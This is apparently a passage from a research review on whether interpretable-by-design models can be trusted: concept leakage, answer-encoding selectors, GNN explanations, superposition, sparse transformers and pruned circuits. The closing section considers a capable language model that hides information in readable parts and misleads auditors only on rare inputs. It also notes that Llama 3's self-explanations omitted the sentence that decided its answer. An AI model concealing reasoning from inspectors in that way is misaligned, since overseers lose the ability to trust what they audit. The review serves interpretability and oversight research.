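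A design whose residual can carry the whole hidden state can easily match an opaque model's accuracy, so equal accuracy alone doesn't settle the dispute. The drop on HellaSwag is evidence of a trade-off in one design at one size, and a better design might avoid it. But no architecture can extract information from a set of concepts that doesn't contain it. A linear classifier using nine animal concepts reaches 76% accuracy even when every concept is correct, while an ordinary network reaches 92%. A more flexible classifier might narrow that gap, but any information missing from the nine concepts has to come from additional named concepts or from a channel that the reader can't interpret.

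## Explanations that select part of the input and encode the answer in the choice

In a select-then-predict model, the selector sees the whole input and picks the words, pixels or graph nodes that the predictor will see. Its choice can itself carry information, which creates a bypass channel. The selected parts may therefore not be the full reason for the answer, even though the predictor sees nothing else.

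### One pixel for every cat

Suppose a model distinguishes photographs of cats from photographs of dogs and shows a single pixel as its explanation. The selector is large enough to recognise the animal by itself, and it picks the top-left pixel for every cat and the bottom-right pixel for every dog. The predictor answers "cat" for a top-left pixel and "dog" for a bottom-right one, whatever the pixel's colour. The model is always right, but the reader sees only a pixel of background, such as carpet or sky, that has nothing to do with either animal.

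Researchers call this encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a text example in which the selector picks a full stop when the answer is "positive" and a comma when it is "negative".

The choice of a single pixel can convey enough information to identify a handwritten digit. An image in the usual 28 × 28 format has 784 pixels, so choosing one can convey up to log₂ 784, or about 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. Leakage through concept values needs finely graded scores, but a selection can encode the answer with only a yes or no for each pixel.

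Joint training rewards the code. Engineers usually train both networks to minimise

prediction error + λ × number of selected features,

where the second term keeps explanations short. Suppose λ is 0.01 and an honest selection needs 40 pixels to bring the prediction error down to 0.10. Its loss is 0.50. The code needs one pixel and has almost no prediction error, so its loss is about 0.01.

Training can produce such a code gradually. If the selector happens to pick the top-left pixel slightly more often for cats, the predictor lowers its error by treating that position as weak evidence of a cat. The selector then lowers the error further by picking that position even more often for cats.

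Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that encoding the answer in the choice of features is the best solution under common conditions. If the input fully determines the answer and has at least as many features as there are classes, a model can reach the lowest loss by selecting at most one feature per input.

They also proved that joint training favours leaving out any feature that only determines which other features matter. In their medical example, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan the relevant evidence, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more relevant. The selector can use the troponin level to pick the relevant image without including the level in its selection.

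### A predictor that can't learn the code

Jethani and colleagues detect encoding by training a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each feature is hidden at random with probability one half. The pattern of visible features then carries no information about the answer, so EVAL-X can learn only from the features' values. If the selector's choices give high accuracy with its own predictor but low accuracy with EVAL-X, the extra accuracy probably came from the answer being encoded in the choice of features.

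Their fix, REAL-X, uses the same idea in training. Its predictor learns from inputs with randomly hidden features, and the selector must select features that are informative to that predictor. The table compares REAL-X with three jointly trained methods on handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
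| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X selected one pixel per image, and its accuracy with EVAL-X was close to chance. BASE-X is the most useful comparison because it shares REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the two networks jointly. Part of the gap between BASE-X and REAL-X may come from explanation length, since REAL-X used a smaller penalty on selected pixels.

EVAL-X's poor result for L2X could partly reflect an unfamiliar kind of input. Its training inputs showed a random half of the 784 pixels, or about 392, so it almost never trained on an input with only one visible pixel. Still, it is hard to see how the value of one pixel could identify a digit 96% of the time.

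On artificial data where one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

The researchers then trained models to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. On data where about half of the hearts were enlarged, L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor and 54.0% accurate with EVAL-X. Two radiologists looked at 50 of the X-rays and ranked the four methods by whether the selected areas were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X's selections contain what a doctor needs, but weaker evidence that the model used those areas as a doctor would.

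Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, showed that L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and the original method for selecting words from text all optimise versions of one objective. Most methods replace hidden features with a constant, such as black, which makes the pattern of selected pixels easy to detect. They propose instead filling the gaps several times with randomly sampled plausible values. This makes the pattern harder to detect, and in their tests it led to more reasonable selections.

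### What the choice adds to the values

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) gave encoding a precise definition. Let v be the set of selected features, a their values and y the answer. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(y | the features v have values a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | the features v have values a).

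In the cat example, the colour of the top-left pixel leaves the probability of a cat near one half. Also knowing that the selector chose this pixel raises the probability to 1. If knowing which inputs were chosen never changes the probability given their values, the explanation shows every informative input that influenced the choice.

The definition also covers the case of the omitted troponin level. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, a, b and c are coin flips worth 0 or 1. If c is 1, the answer equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The selector reads c, then shows only a if c is 1 and only b if c is 0. Someone who knows only the value of a can predict the answer correctly with probability 0.7. If they also know that the selector chose a, they can infer that c is 1, and the probability rises to 0.9.

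EVAL-X doesn't reliably penalise this kind of encoding. An explanation's score is the average logarithm of the probability that EVAL-X gives to the right answer, so higher is better. The encoding selector scores 0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3, or −0.44. A selector that can't encode anything, because it always shows a, scores only −0.61. Puli and colleagues prove that the highest possible EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation that doesn't encode. But when a limit on length makes that score unattainable, an encoding explanation can score highest.

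Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the answer that the choice adds to the values).

In the coin example, the choice adds about 0.10 units of information. With α = 20, as in the paper's experiments, the encoding selector's score falls to about −2.5. An explanation free of encoding should score no lower than −0.69, the score for guessing between two equally likely answers.

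The scores were tested on pictures that each combined a coloured area with two photographs of cats or dogs. The colour determined which photograph set the right answer. The table includes ROAR, an older test that removes the selected part of the input and measures how well a newly trained model does without it.

| Explanation shows | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the photograph that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
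| Always the lower photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the photograph that counts | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position gives the answer | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR gives its top score to an explanation that hides the colour, because removing the photograph that determines the answer leaves nothing to predict it from. When allowed to show only one patch, REAL-X produced this explanation for every picture. Training the predictor separately therefore prevents it from learning an arbitrary code, but doesn't stop the selector from using information that the explanation leaves out.

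Explanations written by a language model can also encode the answer in the choice of words. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short texts such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it used to decide. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78.

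STRIPE-X depends on estimated probabilities, and an error of 0.02 in the information term becomes 0.4 when multiplied by α = 20. A smaller α reduces this problem but lets weak encoding go undetected. The theorem shows only that some sufficiently large α ranks a given encoding explanation below a given honest one, so no single value is guaranteed to work for every such pair. The estimates also require enough examples of each selection. The Llama 3 evaluation used the five most common selections, but an image model might never select the same set of pixels twice.

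### Graph networks that point to irrelevant nodes

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Self-explaining graph networks select a part of the graph and classify the whole from that part. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that, if the predictor is always correct and the selector makes yes-or-no choices, the usual losses are lowest exactly when each explanation is the smallest part that gets the right label by itself. They call these trivial explanations.

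An explanation that selects part of the input can be correct and still reveal little about how the model decides. For example, one rule might accept any graph with an edge, while another accepts only graphs in which every node has an edge. For a triangle, a single edge is a trivial explanation under both rules, so a reader can't tell which rule the network follows. Under the first rule, removing that edge wouldn't change the answer, because two others remain. The explanation therefore scores zero on a measure that requires it to be both sufficient and necessary.

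These networks give more reliable explanations on many practical tasks. If the label depends on whether a pattern is present, such as a particular group of atoms, the smallest sufficient part is that pattern. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) prove that trivial explanations then remain sufficient whatever else the graph contains.

That analysis assumes a predictor that labels every part correctly. When training also shapes the predictor, the selector can again encode the answer in its choice. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, illustrate this with graphs that contain red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node. The task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The selector compares the two counts, then shows the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. They prove that five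 existing designs can reach the lowest possible loss in this way.

They then deliberately trained networks to give such explanations. A design called GSAT learned to select background regions in graphs made from handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.8%. When the explanation for a sentence's sentiment was its punctuation marks, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.6%.

Networks that nobody had manipulated also gave similar explanations after the researchers tuned them to give short ones. The table shows how often a new test, EST, rejected the explanations as insufficient.

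| Network and data | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 98.9 | 86.8 | Green or violet nodes |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit |
| SMGNN, sentences | 83.0 | 4.3 | Emotional words |
| GSAT, sentences | 84.0 | 0.0 | The whole sentence |

The same design gave meaningless explanations for digits and sensible ones for sentences, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the outcome. The last row shows that an explanation can pass the test without being useful, because one that includes the whole input is always sufficient.

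EST checks whether the answer changes when the selected part is kept and only some of the remaining graph is removed. Suppose a network's answer depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Given a graph with three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet, it selects the green node as its explanation. An older test deletes everything except that node. With no red or blue nodes left, blue still doesn't outnumber red, so the network selects the green node again and the explanation passes. EST might instead keep the green node, the violet node and one blue node. Blue now outnumbers red, so the answer changes and EST rejects the explanation.

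The older test rejected 12% to 32% of the deliberately misleading explanations for the coloured graphs, depending on the network, and EST rejected 48% or 49%. Using more trial graphs raised EST's rate to about 65%. EST can also reject good explanations, because a partial graph may change the answer merely by being unlike the training graphs. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues had already found in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025) that an explanation can do well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another.

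Another check is to give the network its own explanation as input and see whether it selects the same part again. Often it doesn't. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace this to the networks' edge scores, which depend partly on neighbouring nodes and edges and so change when those neighbours are given less weight. In four designs tested on a standard artificial data set, the edges that mattered for the label mostly kept their scores, but the scores of many irrelevant edges changed.

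Heavy pressure for short explanations weakened this pattern. In one network, accuracy fell from around 95% to 97% under mild pressure to 81% under the strongest, where even the scores of important edges varied with their surroundings.

Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct explanations. They multiply each edge's first score by 1 − η × (change between the two runs), where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up at 0.4, below an edge that stays at 0.7. Across four network designs and four data sets, the correction improved agreement with the known important edges in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 points, and required about 4% to 6% more computation.

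The correction removes noise, but it wouldn't reveal that a network encodes its answer in its choice of node. If the network selects only the violet node as its explanation and then receives only that node as input, it has nothing else to select, so its second explanation matches the first.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, add an adversarial selector to remove the incentive to encode the answer in the selection. The predictor, Arthur, sees part of an input without knowing whether Merlin or the adversary, Morgana, selected it. Training rewards Merlin for selections that lead Arthur to the right class and Morgana for selections that lead him to a wrong one. Arthur can also answer "don't know".

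Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and both kinds of picture show sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code in which sea means boat and sky means island. Morgana can then select the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur must stop treating sea and sky as evidence. Merlin can then succeed only by showing something that distinguishes the classes, such as a sail.

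The opponent, Morgana, also works against hidden switches like c in the coin example. If the answer equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, Morgana can show the irrelevant coin, which gives the wrong answer whenever a and b differ.

The guarantee concerns precision. Take Merlin's selection from a random input and find all the inputs that contain the same feature. Precision is the average share of them that belong to the same class as the original. For two equally common classes, sea has a precision of 0.5 and a perfect feature has a precision of 1. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

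precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

ε_c is the rate at which Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's selections, and ε_s is the rate at which Morgana makes Arthur give the wrong class. Both rates are for the worse of the two classes. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. All three can be measured on test data. If both error rates are 0.05 and B, κ and α are all 1, precision is at least 0.90.

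The other two quantities are much harder to determine. α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs that contain the features Merlin uses. If Morgana is weak, ε_s is low even when Arthur is easy to fool, and a small α corrects for this.

κ describes an awkward kind of data. Suppose one class has six pictures with a different fruit in each and one picture with six fish. The other class has six pictures with one of those fish in each and one picture with all six fruits. Each fruit appears once in each class, so no single fruit is informative. Yet the code "fruit means the first class, fish means the second" works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only in the other two. Here κ is 6. With κ = 6 and error rates of 0.05, the guaranteed precision drops from 0.90 to 0.71.

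Nobody can currently calculate κ for a complex data set. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and α stay moderate, and conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find feature sets with a large κ. The theorem also covers only two classes and inputs with a definite label.

An experiment on census data tested whether the opponent, Morgana, prevents concealment. The classifier, Arthur, was trained to accept only men, with one feature selected by Merlin as the explanation. Merlin was penalised for showing the person's sex. When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin selected "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur inferred the person's sex from which feature was selected. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped Merlin from showing sex, but accuracy fell to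 45%, so the classifier no longer discriminated.

The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex. When they left these features in, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. The guarantee doesn't exclude such features, because they are informative, so an auditor has to recognise them as stand-ins.

The bound also held in tests on pairs of handwritten digits, where the same selection recurred in enough images to measure precision directly. It was close to the measured precision for large selections and much too low for very small ones.

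Selecting pixels works poorly on harder images. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) found that the pixel version was 15.3% accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and 35.1% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 81.5% and 76.0% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, Arthur still avoided giving a wrong class for 96.3% of Morgana's selections, but a high score is easier to reach because "don't know" counts as a success.

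When Merlin and Morgana selected 32 concept scores instead of pixels, accuracy rose to 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 67.0% on ImageNet, and Morgana almost never succeeded. But the concept scores come from CLIP, so the explanation is only as good as CLIP is at matching pictures to phrases. Exact combinations of continuous scores also rarely recur, which makes precision hard to measure. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a verified guarantee for these models.

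An opponent can't expose a shortcut that holds throughout the training data. In one test on computer-generated scenes, the concept model trained with an opponent was 99.4% accurate when a misleading clue was present and 94.2% accurate when it was absent. A similar concept model trained without an opponent was about as accurate without the clue, at 95.0%. When 5% of the training scenes lacked the clue, the model trained with an opponent reached 98.9% and the other reached 96.1%.

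## Sparse language models and readable neurons

A select-then-predict model shows which part of the input reached the predictor, but the predictor is still an ordinary network. Some researchers instead try to make a language model's internals readable, so that each neuron has one meaning and a person can follow its connections. Ordinary training can work against this, because a network sometimes lowers its loss by using the same neurons for several unrelated things.

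### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

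The geometry explains why overlap works better when features are rare. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of its two numbers with that feature's arrow. If one feature is present with strength 1, its own reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and those for the other two are −0.81. An activation function that turns negative values into zero removes the −0.81s, and subtracting a small constant first removes the 0.31s as well. But if two features that aren't neighbours are present together, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62.

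If each of the five features is independently present in 10% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present half of the time. So when features are rare, occasionally confusing them does less harm than leaving three of them out. Many features of text are rare, since few passages mention any particular city or chemical.

An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which tends to align features with single neurons. Superposition has the opposite effect and, on this account, produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The label "cat" would be true of that neuron but incomplete, like the label "sports" on a unit that also encodes gender. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results extend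 to real networks.

### An activation function that hid what it suppressed

Three months earlier, many of the same researchers at Anthropic had tried to train language models with less superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total. SoLU multiplies each number by its share, so it leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). It therefore preserves a feature that occupies one neuron but removes most of the strength of a feature spread across many.

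In blinded tests, people could quickly find a plausible meaning for 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. But SoLU on its own made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this loss in performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. This step subtracts the average from a list of values and rescales the result to a standard size.

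The normalisation after SoLU can also restore what SoLU suppressed. SoLU turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). Subtracting the average, 0.19, gives (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25), and rescaling gives (1, −1, 1, −1) again. People inspected the values before normalisation, where a spread-out pattern looks faint, but the next layer received it at full strength. The division inside softmax changes only the values people inspect because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, it has no effect on the model's output once normalisation follows it.

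They found theoretical and experimental evidence that some features persisted in this way, and concluded that at least part of the recovered performance may come from superposition "smuggled through in smaller activations". They still considered SoLU worthwhile because people could understand more neurons than before. But the features that remained spread out may have become harder to find.

### Cutting the connections

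SoLU changed how neurons respond but left their connections dense. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a way to remove most of the connections. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in every weight matrix and sets the others to zero. It gradually keeps fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons.

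The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the list of numbers that carries information between layers. Switching a node off fixes its output at its average value over the training text, which is called mean ablation. Gradient descent then adjusted the switches, but not the model, to find the smallest circuit that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

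Pruning the sparse models this way produced circuits about 16 times smaller than those from dense models. The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quote, and another has a positive value for double quotes and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

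The circuit for closing nested lists gives stronger evidence that pruning can find real mechanisms, because researchers used it to predict a new failure of the full model. That is a harder test than accuracy on the circuit's own task. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 50 tokens give only 0.04, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake very long nested lists for flat ones. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

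Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable, though a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret. According to the paper, such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Sparsity also doesn't remove superposition completely. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Some values also carry information in their exact size, as leaky concept scores do.

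### A circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026, Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme, repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks that involved choosing pronouns. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller.

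Drori then used pruning to look for a circuit that shouldn't exist. In the ordinary task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and predicts "she". In the nonsense version, it had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but 30 is still very few. Nothing in the stories would have taught the model this rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

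Deleting nodes can create behaviour because the effects of nodes often cancel out. Suppose that, after a male name, one node adds 3 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 3, so the pair has no net effect in the full model. If pruning deletes only the second node, "is" gets an extra 3 points, and the remaining node looks like part of a mechanism for predicting "is".

Layer normalisation also helps small circuits produce confident answers. With most nodes gone, the values that reach the last normalisation step are smaller, so the step magnifies them more. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's level, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy.

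Some nodes also changed roles. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another appeared to recognise questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. Labels based on how these nodes behave in the pruned model would be correct for the circuit but wrong for the original model.

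The clearest test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori pruned on examples where the two people had different genders. A circuit can get all of these right either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun a mean probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the second rule. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero for these sentences.

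The gaming occurred in the search for small, accurate circuits, while the language model's weights stayed fixed. Drori draws no conclusion against sparse training. The results also don't show how badly OpenAI's own circuits are affected, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. But the 16-fold advantage of sparse models depends on pruning, and Drori suggests measuring it again with a procedure that also tests faithfulness.

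A researcher who had seen similar effects when pruning other kinds of circuits replied with a proposal for such a test. It would delete random subsets of what lies outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to cause errors, instead of deleting all of it. In the example with scores of 3 and −3, the second node would then sometimes be present, and the false circuit would fail. The adversary needs limits, because it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The researcher's version makes it choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of examples.

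### One weight at a time

A circuit explains one task, but a connection in it may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines when each weight matters across the whole range of training text, without choosing a task. The researchers set a single weight to zero, find the places where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write short rules that describe those places. One weight, for example, matters mainly at the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

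A rule about a weight is tested by removing the weight, then restoring it only where the rule applies and, separately, only where it doesn't. Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0009, that recovers 10%. To pass, a rule must apply to no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight must recover at least 75% of the effect where the rule applies and at most 25% where it doesn't.

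The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The last column includes only weights whose rule passed reliably across ten more text samples.

| Model | Same text (%) | New text (%) | Reliably (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

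*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version of the study listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports ranges on new text of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. This stricter test lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text.

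This method doesn't optimise a circuit, so Drori's criticism of pruning doesn't apply to it. But it chooses the best of about 100 candidate rules, so the tests on new text matter. Rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have roles that the rules can't express, since most rules involve only one or two neighbouring tokens and can't capture whether a phrase refers to a person. A successful rule also shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. One neuron seemed to detect numbers, but different input weights had separate rules for numbers with one, two or three digits, so even a correct label for the neuron left out much of what it did.

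### Readable neurons in ordinary models

The case for sparse models and for SoLU rests partly on the belief that neurons in ordinary language models are mostly unreadable, but several studies in 2026 challenged this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons represent a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to re-express a layer's values as a few features from a long list. If neurons work as well, researchers can trace circuits without this extra network and the errors it introduces.

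In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of this evidence came from an image network in which almost no neurons in the last layer had seemed readable. With ordinary architectural improvements, meant only to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

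Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's value, so positive and negative values count separately. Many jobs that seem unrelated have a common history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary, and these percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the audits include.

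*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking program and the Gospels, and in both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs alone look like a mixture of unrelated topics, and an automated description based on them didn't mention John.

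The test only rules out neurons that add several concepts at once, so a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would still pass. A reader who sees only the neuron's label could then be wrong about which concept mattered.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting the neuron's strong activations token by token was harder. Replacing the neuron with these predictions repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing it as the best possible replacement of this kind could. The researchers also found that most neurons have one dominant role, though some are polysemantic.

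Tigges and colleagues studied a model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation that includes 286,000 neurons is too long for a person to read, even if each neuron has a clear label.

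### What special architectures still offer

If Cammarata is right, ordinary models already have neurons with mostly clear roles, so designers can get them without SoLU, sparse weights or a 100-fold increase in compute. This is consistent with the findings about individual weights, because a dense neuron can have a clear role even though thousands of weights contribute to it, each with an effect too small or too varied to describe. The dense models in that study were also much smaller than Qwen3-32B.

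Connections between readable neurons may still be hard to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the compression occurs mainly in the residual stream, where it is needed much more. If so, many separate connections have to pass through the same few numbers. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer network. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the predicted probability of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model usually override this connection, so it has little effect, but someone who read the connections in order of size would start with a useless one.

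That study wrote out every direct connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. Removing the 70% with the least effect barely reduced performance, but the helpful connections that remained still outnumbered the original model's parameters. Sparse training leaves far fewer connections to read, which is a better argument for it than the claim that ordinary neurons are disordered.

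The labels on ordinary neurons are also post-hoc explanations, and most of the evidence for them comes from strong activations on ordinary text, whereas SoLU's hidden features were in weak activations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers turned to reverse engineering partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A 2.9% rise in average loss could reflect a slight effect on all text or a severe effect on a small part of it, so the effect of removing the weak activations would also have to be tested on unusual inputs.

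## A capable model with a reason to hide

In the experiments described so far, readable parts became misleading because of the ordinary training objective or because a person tampered with them. None of the models changed its concept scores or prototypes depending on who would look at them. A capable language model, unlike a bird classifier, has information about its readers, because its training text describes how people inspect and grade models, and developers then train it further by rewarding outputs a grader approves.

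A model with a reason to hide could come to behave differently depending on what a reader is likely to conclude, which would make ordinary tests less informative. A leaky concept score leaks on test photographs as much as on any others, so an auditor can measure the leak. But if a model's readable parts misled only when something depended on it, in one input out of 10,000, an auditor who checked 1,000 random inputs would miss every case with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Baniecki and Biecek's altered PIP-Nets, which reversed their diagnosis only when a mark was present, show that a readable architecture can contain behaviour this selective, although in that case people had put it there.

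### What hiding would require

A model can hide information in a readable architecture only if three conditions hold, so preventing any one of them prevents hiding. Some channel must have spare capacity to carry information that its label doesn't describe. Something must reward the model for using that capacity. And the tests that people actually run must fail to reveal it.

| Design | Spare capacity | Does ordinary training reward its use? | A test that could reveal it |
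|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | Patch vectors that depend on the rest of the photograph | Yes | Change the pixels outside the box |
| Soft concepts, joint training | The exact size of each score | Yes | Replace the scores with true values |
| Hard concepts, independent training | Very little | No | Compare the concepts with labels from another source |
| Named concepts with a bypass channel | Unnamed units and any remainder | Yes | Predict from the named concepts alone |
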